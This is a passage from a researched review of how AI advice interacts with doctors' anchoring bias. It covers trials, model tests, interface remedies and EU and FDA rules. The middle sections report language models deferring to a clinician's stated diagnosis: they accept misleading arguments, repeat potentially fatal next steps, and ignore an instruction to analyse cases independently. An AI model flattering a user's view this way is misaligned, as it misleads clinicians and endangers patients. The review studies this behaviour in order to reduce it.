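These gaps come from BIT's regression table. In its chart, the gap for the compulsory chatbot is about 2,000, which is still tiny. The compulsory chatbot also raised the median estimate after the low anchor by about 8,200, bringing it close to the truth, so estimates became more accurate as well as more alike. The chatbot that only asked questions made no reliable difference, which suggests that people needed an answer more than encouragement to reflect.

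The dropout is a serious problem because people who found the chatbot tedious may differ from those who kept using it. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions, the reduction in anchoring could shrink substantially or even reverse.

The chatbot's instructions included the question and its random number, so it was not independent of the anchor. It presumably did well because the number of births in the US is widely published. There is no published figure for the chance that a particular patient has a clot. In the same study, making people use the chatbot also strengthened another bias, the decoy effect, in which an obviously inferior option makes a similar one look better. BIT found that the chatbot could identify the decoy and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

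An experiment on used cars gives a less encouraging result. In *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (2023), Haag, Stingl and colleagues asked 390 people in Germany to estimate the market price of six cars. Some saw a traffic light next to the seller's price, which was green if an AI model classified the price as fair and red if the price was more than 20% away from the model's estimate. The researchers conclude that the light reduced anchoring on unfair prices.

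They based this on a comparison between red and green lights, but their regression also allows a comparison with people who had no help. When the price was unfair, estimates were about €5,300 from the seller's price without help and about €5,800 with a red light, a difference probably too small to distinguish from chance. The clearer effect was that a green light moved people about €1,900 closer to a fair price, so the AI helped people to trust a good anchor more than it helped them to resist a bad one.

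In a second experiment, Haag and colleagues left out the seller's price and showed an advertisement with a price tag of €60,000. The advertisement raised the average estimate from about €9,400 to €10,400, but it had no effect in the experiment that also showed the seller's price. A relevant number therefore seems able to displace an irrelevant one, although the law students who heard two sentencing demands seem to have settled on one or the other.

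Earlier work on business software shows a similar pattern. Haag and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which such software reduced the effect of an irrelevant anchor but not of one related to the task. *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System* (1998) also found that users relied less on anchoring. If the 2019 result holds in medicine, software would correct for a stray number on a form more easily than for a colleague's plausible but mistaken estimate.

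### Doctors who have already answered

Several studies have asked doctors to answer questions, shown them AI advice and let them revise their answers. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor who described feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. The actor was a white man for half the doctors and a Black woman for the others. The doctors also saw a heart trace and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they read advice from GPT-4 or asked it questions themselves, and could then revise their answer.

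Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The first question had the most room for improvement, since only 12% of the doctors chose the right action, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. Most of the others wanted a stress test in two or three days.

Goh and colleagues conclude that doctors will change their decisions in response to AI rather than anchor on their first answers. The trial shows that doctors don't cling to every answer, but it is weak evidence about anchoring. Doctors were randomly assigned a patient, but all of them had access to the AI, so no group reconsidered its answers without help. People can also adjust their answers in the right direction but not far enough. Even with the advice, between a fifth and a third of the answers were wrong.

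GPT-4 also had the advantage of a written description of a subtle abnormality in the heart trace, which the doctors had to spot for themselves. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, because the patient's risk category was the same with or without the abnormality. They also found that later versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead, so a repeat of the trial might give different results.

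Newer studies report similar gains, but they also lack a group that made a second attempt without AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 doctors scored higher on five cases after seeing an AI's candidate diagnoses, and the differences between junior and senior doctors disappeared. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after AI help on the same day.

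Emergency doctors also revised missed diagnoses in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026). A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, which can be hard to see on an X-ray. After an AI alert, the doctors said they would order a CT scan in about two thirds of the subtle cases they had missed. The study shows that a correct alert can overturn a wrong first reading, but it couldn't test whether doctors would reject a false alert because the AI was right about every image.

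### Before or after the first diagnosis

Software can suggest diagnoses before the doctor has settled on one. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a randomised trial by Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), found that this made family doctors more accurate with computer-simulated patients. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, by Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), presents a prototype that added early suggestions to the doctors' ordinary record system. As *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* describes, the doctor typed in the patient's main problem and immediately saw a list of possible diagnoses suited to the patient's age and sex. The doctor then talked to the patient, an actor, with that list in mind.

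Some decision support tools try to prevent an anchor from forming, which may be easier than removing one. A list of possible diagnoses shown at the start of a consultation can still change which questions the doctor asks. By the end, the doctor has already gathered the evidence with one diagnosis in mind.

Lists of possible diagnoses do not always help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), radiologists who received such a list from a language model were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, but the 95% confidence interval (−4.0 to 9.0) is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm.

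The trial that comes closest to testing a critique also compared the two orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors a customised GPT-4 that was instructed to analyse the case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's. The comparison listed each diagnosis, showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and set out the evidence for and against.

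The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted their answers into the AI system and decided whether to revise them. Graders who did not know where the answers came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

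| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors using ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The doctors who answered first improved by 6.8 points after seeing the analysis (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6). Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. So answering first did not stop doctors from improving, although some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

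The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This would fit with the other doctors being held back by their own first diagnosis. But doctors who saw the AI first may also have copied it more, which would have helped because the AI was good at these cases. With a worse AI, the same order might have done harm.

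The trial can't show whether the critique itself helped, because no group received the AI's analysis without it. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which ordinary ChatGPT did not significantly improve doctors' scores on the same cases, and they credit their customised design for the difference. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs, so the later group may have been better at using it. Everett and colleagues ran their trial in the winter of 2024–25, and we can infer little from its scores about how current models would perform.

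### Are language models free of anchors?

An AI can correct a doctor's anchor only if the anchor doesn't also influence the AI. Even arbitrary numbers can influence language models. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how anchors changed the probabilities that six open-source models gave to possible answers. The answers mostly shifted towards the anchor, by amounts that varied a lot between models. The questions were general rather than medical.

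In tests, large language models have shown an effect that resembles diagnostic anchoring. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that in step-by-step triage, models stay too close to the patient's initial complaint. In *CLIMB* (2026), simulated patients had two equally severe diseases, and GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to find the one whose symptoms came up first, even though it had been told not to stop at one diagnosis.

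Wording can also affect a model's diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested 12 open models on the same facts in a clinician's words or in a patient's. In one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, from the clinician's version, and 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia from the patient's. Larger models were more accurate, but the researchers found no sign that they anchored less. Some models that improved little when told to ignore the patient's way of speaking did better when they first rewrote the account in clinical language.

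Models can also persist in their own mistakes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that diagnosed an infection and kept that diagnosis through three rounds of new information, though the main problem was a blood disorder that had returned. The paper gives five examples of anchoring, from three models, but these don't show how often it occurs.

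None of these tests gave a model a referral letter with a diagnosis in it. Such a diagnosis might have a stronger effect than the order of symptoms, since it looks like an expert opinion. The closest evidence comes from studies that gave models a doctor's view of the case.

### What happens when the AI sees the doctor's view

The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was told to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the researchers noticed that its "independent" analysis often resembled what the doctor had just pasted in. They checked 58 cases. When the input included the doctor's answers, the AI's analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the AI had only the case, its analysis contained all three of the diagnoses a doctor had given for that case 3% of the time. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was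 small and covered only two patients, but the difference is too large to be coincidence, so the instruction had not worked.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of newer models. It tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult published cases, running each case 20 times. The models answered with the case alone, and again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps that either included or left out the correct diagnosis.

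With a good list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Much of this gain may be copying, because the answer was on the list. With a misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The researchers also argued for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one.

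| Model | Change after a misleading list (points) | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | −11.7 | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen3-80B, with extended reasoning | −3.9 | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 | 26–28% | 6–7% |

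GPT-4o agreed with almost any argument, so its agreement was almost no evidence that an argument was correct. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering were much harder to mislead, but they also rejected most of the correct arguments. A model that is hard to persuade is the better choice for undoing an anchor, but a worse one when the doctor has information that the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks.

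The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. Of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 attempts, and the version of Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning repeated 11%. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of a model's attempts removed most of these steps, along with about a fifth of the helpful ones.

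When Lopez and colleagues added a doctor's statement of uncertainty, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", to a misleading list, GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis about as often as it did with no list. Good lists still helped. But an anchored doctor usually feels confident and so has no reason to add the warning.

### How the notes pass the anchor on

Hospital software often works from the patient's record, which contains other people's conclusions as well as facts. Martínez and Martínez point out that records prominently display preliminary diagnoses, triage categories and reasons for referral. Suppose a nurse writes "heart failure" for a breathless patient, and the doctor reads it and adds the same diagnosis to the notes. A language model that summarises the record finds the diagnosis twice and puts heart failure at the top of its list. The doctor seems to have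 three opinions that agree, but all of them began with the nurse's entry.

Deleting the words "heart failure" would not fully solve this. A doctor who suspects heart failure asks about swollen ankles and sleeping upright, and may not ask about a recent long flight. The notes then contain evidence for one disease and little about the other, so an AI that relies on them will also favor heart failure, even if its input doesn't include the diagnosis. The assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

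Training may make this worse, because developers commonly reward language models for answers that human raters prefer, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Everett and colleagues suggest this as one reason their AI followed the doctors. This tendency to agree may affect patients too. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a patient tells a model which diagnosis they favour.

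An invented example shows how much an independent opinion is worth. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 60% of the time. An AI that works from the facts alone gives the same diagnosis in 75% of the cases where the doctor is right and 10% of those where the doctor is wrong. If the two agree, the chance that the doctor is right rises to:

(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 92%

Now suppose the AI also receives the doctor's diagnosis, and as a result agrees in 90% of the cases where the doctor is right and 45% of those where the doctor is wrong:

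(0.6 × 0.90) / (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.45) = 75%

An AI that has been given the doctor's diagnosis agrees with it more often, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. A doctor who doesn't know the AI had the diagnosis will treat a 75% chance of being right as a 92% chance. The AI is also less likely to disagree when the doctor is wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most.

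Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list of diagnoses before telling it what the clinician thinks, at least for models that conform easily. The clinician can still write down an opinion first, provided that the AI doesn't receive it. Any critique can come in a separate step, after the software has saved its own analysis. Withholding the clinician's opinion would probably work better than instructing the AI to ignore it, which failed in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

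Neither step helps if nobody has asked the patient about the flight. In that case, the most useful output would be a question for the doctor to ask the patient.

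## Which ways of presenting AI advice reduce its pull?

Withholding the clinician's opinion from an AI keeps its advice independent of that opinion, but the clinician may still follow the advice when it is wrong. Psychologists' decades of experiments on weakening the pull of misleading numbers are a good place to look for remedies.

### Warnings, rewards and counterarguments

Warnings and rewards for accuracy do little to reduce anchoring. Wilson and colleagues found that anchors still influenced people who had been warned about the effect or given an incentive to be accurate.

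Epley and Gilovich thought that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves, and argued in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) that warnings and payments could reduce the bias from those anchors. An AI's estimate is supplied to the doctor, so even on their view hospitals shouldn't expect much from a banner that warns about anchoring.

Teaching people about bias has also had disappointing results. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes a controlled trial in which medical students who learned strategies for catching their own biases made no fewer diagnostic errors. The Pakistani doctors who followed ChatGPT's faulty advice had taken a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician calls their problem a "fluency trap", because the errors sounded plausible.

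Asking people to argue against the anchor works better than warning them about it. In 2000, Mussweiler and two colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. The price had less influence on experts who first had to give reasons against it. Unlike a warning, having to do this made them think of new facts about the car.

Debiasing measures also worked in the preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. Anchors had more effect on people under cognitive load, who had to keep something else in mind at the same time, as doctors on a busy ward usually do. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, so clearing the software's figure from the screen before the doctor answers would probably help little. Whether the anchor was a precise number also mattered little.

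The overall pattern fitted insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility, but counterarguments could help on either theory.

There is less evidence from law. Debiasing seemed to limit anchoring in the experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled, but in a passage that Palo Alto University quotes, they call it premature to base policy on so little data. They preferred to replace a bad anchor with a better one by giving decision-makers a relevant number, such as the average award in similar cases.

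### Less reliance on all advice, or only on bad advice?

The anchors in most of these experiments were useless, so the less they influenced people the better. But AI advice is often right, so a measure that makes doctors follow it less can do more harm than good.

Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. Working alone, the doctor would be right in 70% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong. Without a remedy, the doctor always follows the AI. The table shows how the doctor's overall accuracy would change if a remedy made the doctor ignore a randomly chosen tenth of the advice, or a tenth of the wrong advice only.

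| Effect of the remedy | AI right in 80% of cases | AI right in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ignores a tenth of all advice | −1.4 points | +1.0 points |
| Doctor ignores a tenth of the wrong advice only | +1.0 points | +2.5 points |

Trials of faulty advice often make the advice wrong in half of the cases, as in the last column. A remedy that only makes doctors more suspicious of the advice looks like a success in such a trial, but it would make diagnoses worse in a clinic with a good AI.

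### Reading the case before the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down an estimate before seeing the AI's estimate avoids counting the AI's evidence twice. In the most relevant experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) and summarised by Bach and colleagues, nineteen radiologists read X-rays with the AI's reading either shown from the start or hidden until they had entered a provisional diagnosis. Those who gave a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful, but took no longer.

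Agreeing less with the AI helps only when the AI is wrong, and there are signs that doctors who have already made up their minds resist good advice too. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) review 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, and point to hospital systems that did not change patients' outcomes because clinicians rejected any advice that conflicted with their first judgement. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw it first, though that difference may be due to chance.

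Whether doctors should see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgement probably depends on how much evidence they have at the start. A family doctor who sees a list of possible diagnoses early can still ask the patient about them. A radiologist has the whole image from the beginning, so loses less by reading it alone first. Few studies compare the two orders directly. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson's team reviewed did so, though the team had left out experiments with fewer than 30 clinicians, such as Fogliato's.

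Some doctors would lose more time than Fogliato's radiologists did if they had to assess each image before seeing the AI's result. Bach's team interviewed eye specialists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, who screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. Their software gives each image a coloured label that shows whether the AI has found anything. The researchers showed six of the specialists a prototype that hid these labels until the doctor had assessed the image.

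Two of the six objected because they used the labels to get through the many healthy eyes quickly, and would now have to study every image themselves first. One of them said "Efficiency is king today," though she thought the new procedure would be ideal if she had unlimited time. The other four were indifferent, mostly because they already ignored the AI or looked at it last. Fogliato's radiologists had to read every X-ray in either order, so reading first added no work. It does add work where the AI is meant to spare doctors some of the reading.

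### Having to ask

Software can also wait until the doctor asks for advice. This takes no time when the doctor doesn't ask, but it is a poor way to select which advice the doctor sees. Doctors have to decide whether to ask before they know whether the advice is good, and those who feel sure of a wrong diagnosis see the least reason to ask.

In the Pakistani trial of faulty advice, doctors could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answer, and the errors still lowered their scores. No group received the answers automatically, so it isn't clear how much having the choice protected the doctors. In BIT's experiment with the general public, the random anchor kept more of its influence when the chatbot was optional than when it was compulsory. The chatbot gave good answers, so making it optional mainly reduced its benefit.

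### Ranges, confidence and wording

An AI that is more certain about some patients than others could show a range around each estimate, which would let doctors rely on it selectively in a way that a single number doesn't. Suppose a doctor with a typical error of 15 points estimates a 20% risk, and the AI estimates 60%. If the range covers about two typical errors on either side, a range of 40% to 80% means the AI's typical error is 10 points. The best weight on its estimate is then 0.69, and the doctor should move to about 48%. A range of 20% to 100% means a typical error of 20 points, so the best weight is 0.36 and the doctor should move only to about 34%.

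Showing a range around the AI's estimate reduces its pull only if the range is accurate and doctors respond to it. People tend to adjust too little for the quality of advice, so a wide range might not reduce the AI's influence as much as it should. Rounding the estimate to suggest uncertainty would probably achieve even less, because the precision of the anchor mattered little in the metastudy.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies in which clinicians saw the AI's level of certainty. In one, this made diagnoses more accurate overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, perhaps because they stopped checking the advice. In the other, explanations of the AI's uncertain advice helped experts but not less experienced clinicians. Showing certainty may therefore move mistakes from cases where the displayed certainty is low to cases where it is high. That is an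 improvement only if the AI is more often right when the displayed certainty is high.

In one of the studies under review, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it was worded as a neutral description of findings. Neutral wording takes no extra time, but it probably reduces the pull of good advice as well as bad.

### Explanations

Explanations of the AI's reasoning are meant to let a doctor check it and reject it when it is faulty, but they have had mixed results. Of the 13 studies in Jackson's review that measured clinicians' performance with explanations, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Clinicians did better with explanations of the advice for a particular patient than with general information about how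 the AI works.

The form of the explanation may account for some of this variation. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. A control group had no AI advice. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

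| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

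The ranges in the last two columns are there because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

Spitzer's team conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning matched wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better partly because they followed good advice more often, and partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it had to reason step by step. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy, but disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong.

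The figures for wrong advice also rest on few cases. Across the 20 cases, GPT-4 made four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis, and seven in the first diagnosis on its lists. The mistakes fell partly on different cases, some of which may have been harder than others. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may also have reached it independently, as the Spanish family doctors often did when the assistant's suggestions were hidden.

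Even so, the large gap between 30% and 63–80% counts against the idea that a list of alternatives protects doctors from the AI's first choice. Spitzer's team suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Early lists helped family doctors, but those doctors could still question the patient.

Step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis, so at an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute they add about half a minute per case. That delay is acceptable for a puzzling scan, but not in a clinic where most images are normal.

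### Prompts to check

The Danish prototype also prompted doctors after they had reached a view. Doctors who found something abnormal had to write a short justification before seeing the AI's assessment. If a doctor found nothing but the AI had found something, the prototype told the doctor, who could then look again. This second look is a version of considering the opposite, with the AI's finding as the counterargument.

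Four of the six specialists thought the second look would help most, because it could catch things they had missed when tired. They were less keen on writing justifications, partly because they already described their findings in the patient's record. Some disliked the feeling that the AI was checking their work. One compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive, because the hospital's AI mistook harmless pigment for disease. Three doubted that any of the measures could make their diagnoses more accurate.

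These are opinions about a prototype, and the researchers did not measure accuracy or time. The added time may be smaller than the doctors feared. In 2018, Denmark had 383 eye specialists for almost 700,000 patients, or about 1,800 each. A 30-second prompt per patient would take a specialist about 15 hours a year. A second look would take less time overall, because it appears only when the AI has found something the doctor has not. Bach's team suggest using such measures occasionally, so that doctors don't feel constantly examined.

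A second look doesn't weaken good advice, and it helps catch what the doctor missed. It does nothing about false alarms and could make them worse, since a tired doctor may give in to a confident-looking mark on an image they read correctly the first time.

### Who is responsible

The Iowa doctors who expected a review of their estimates were no less anchored than the others, so telling doctors that they will answer for any mistake may not reduce anchoring. A newer trial had a similar result for AI advice, although one version of this approach did work.

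Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), recruited 105 licensed doctors in China and analysed data from the 96 who passed the attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten cases from the national licensing examination, rated their confidence, and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. Doctors could revise their own diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's.

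One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another that the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third received a reminder about responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's. A control group read nothing about responsibility.

| Group (24 doctors each) | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
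| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made no difference. Doctors who shared responsibility became much worse at judging their own accuracy. They were probably less accurate too, although the difference from the control group may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −19.9 to 0.7 points). The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7).

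The reminder worked without weakening the AI's influence. Doctors who received it agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, and about as often as those with equal responsibility. Yet the reminder and equal-responsibility groups ended 22 points apart, so they presumably differed in which diagnoses they changed. If that is right, the reminder made doctors more selective, as a good remedy should. Doctors who received the reminder also found the task less tiring than the control group did.

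The result needs to be replicated before hospitals act on it. Each group had only 24 doctors, who knew which statement they had read. The gap of 0.04 between confidence and accuracy is also surprisingly small for people who were wrong more than a quarter of the time. It is plausible only if it compares each doctor's average confidence with their average accuracy, which can match even if the doctor is confident about the wrong cases. Liu and Wu warn that doctors may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day. A reminder that depends on the doctor and the AI disagreeing also can't help when both make the same mistake.

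### A remedy that is itself an anchor

One trial combined several of these ideas. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues in Lahore randomly split 72 doctors who had training in AI into two groups. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

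The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a nudge, which changes how the software presents a choice while leaving people free to decide. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which the trial's registry entry calls an "anchoring cue". It was meant to anchor doctors' expectations to the fact that the model makes mistakes. Each recommendation below it had a numerical rating and a coloured light.

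Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant an average above it but short of 100%, and green meant an average of 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 70% and 60% would average 73% and produce a red light, while ratings of 99% from all three models would produce an orange one.

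Blinded reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors given the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial by the same group, faulty advice in three of six cases lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points. If the loss was similar here, the nudge recovered roughly half of it, though the confidence interval is compatible with anything from a tenth to nearly all.

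The accuracy figure probably contributed less than the lights. It was the same for every case, so it couldn't help doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones. It may even have encouraged too much trust, because the trial's recommendations were right only half the time, and leading models normally score much higher on standard tests. Elsewhere, such figures have not made clinicians more cautious. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which accuracy figures increased trust in the AI, and a description of QCancer's accuracy hardly affected how far British family doctors moved towards its score. The trial gave both parts of the nudge to the same doctors, so it can't separate their effects.

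In principle, the lights could reduce reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on correct advice. How well they would do this in a hospital depends on whether the three models recognise real mistakes. In the trial, people inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, and other models may detect these more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself. One of the three models had also written the recommendations, and the others may miss the same errors it does. A confident wrong answer with an orange light, or even a green one, could be more persuasive than the same answer with no light.

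Half of the recommendations were wrong, so general suspicion of the advice would also have raised scores. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the two groups on the three sound recommendations alone, then repeat the trial with a realistic error rate. The trial also doesn't show how much time the method would take in practice, since the doctors had about 75 minutes for six cases, far longer than most clinics allow. Investigating a red light takes much longer than reading the colour, and under these rules most recommendations would get a red or orange light.

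### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of this tendency, understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override it. These rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. EY, the accounting firm, lists medical devices among those products.

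Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy if it means only warning them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives its radiologists ten seconds per image can undo any safeguards the provider has built in. But the Act requires providers to design systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively, which leaves room for better measures than a warning.

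The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate as a medical device. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs are not medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It expects the bias to be worse in emergencies, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption.

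The agency also recommends a plain description of the patients the software is meant for, the data it uses, how its developers tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the information about the patient in question. The last item is the most promising, because clinicians did better with explanations specific to a patient. In this guidance, the agency does not ask developers to show that doctors catch the software's mistakes.

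The FDA also treats a list of options as supporting a doctor's judgement and a single specific instruction as closer to replacing it, though it does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. The radiology experiment gives some reason to doubt that lists are safer, because radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong answers at least twice as often when it gave them a list of five.
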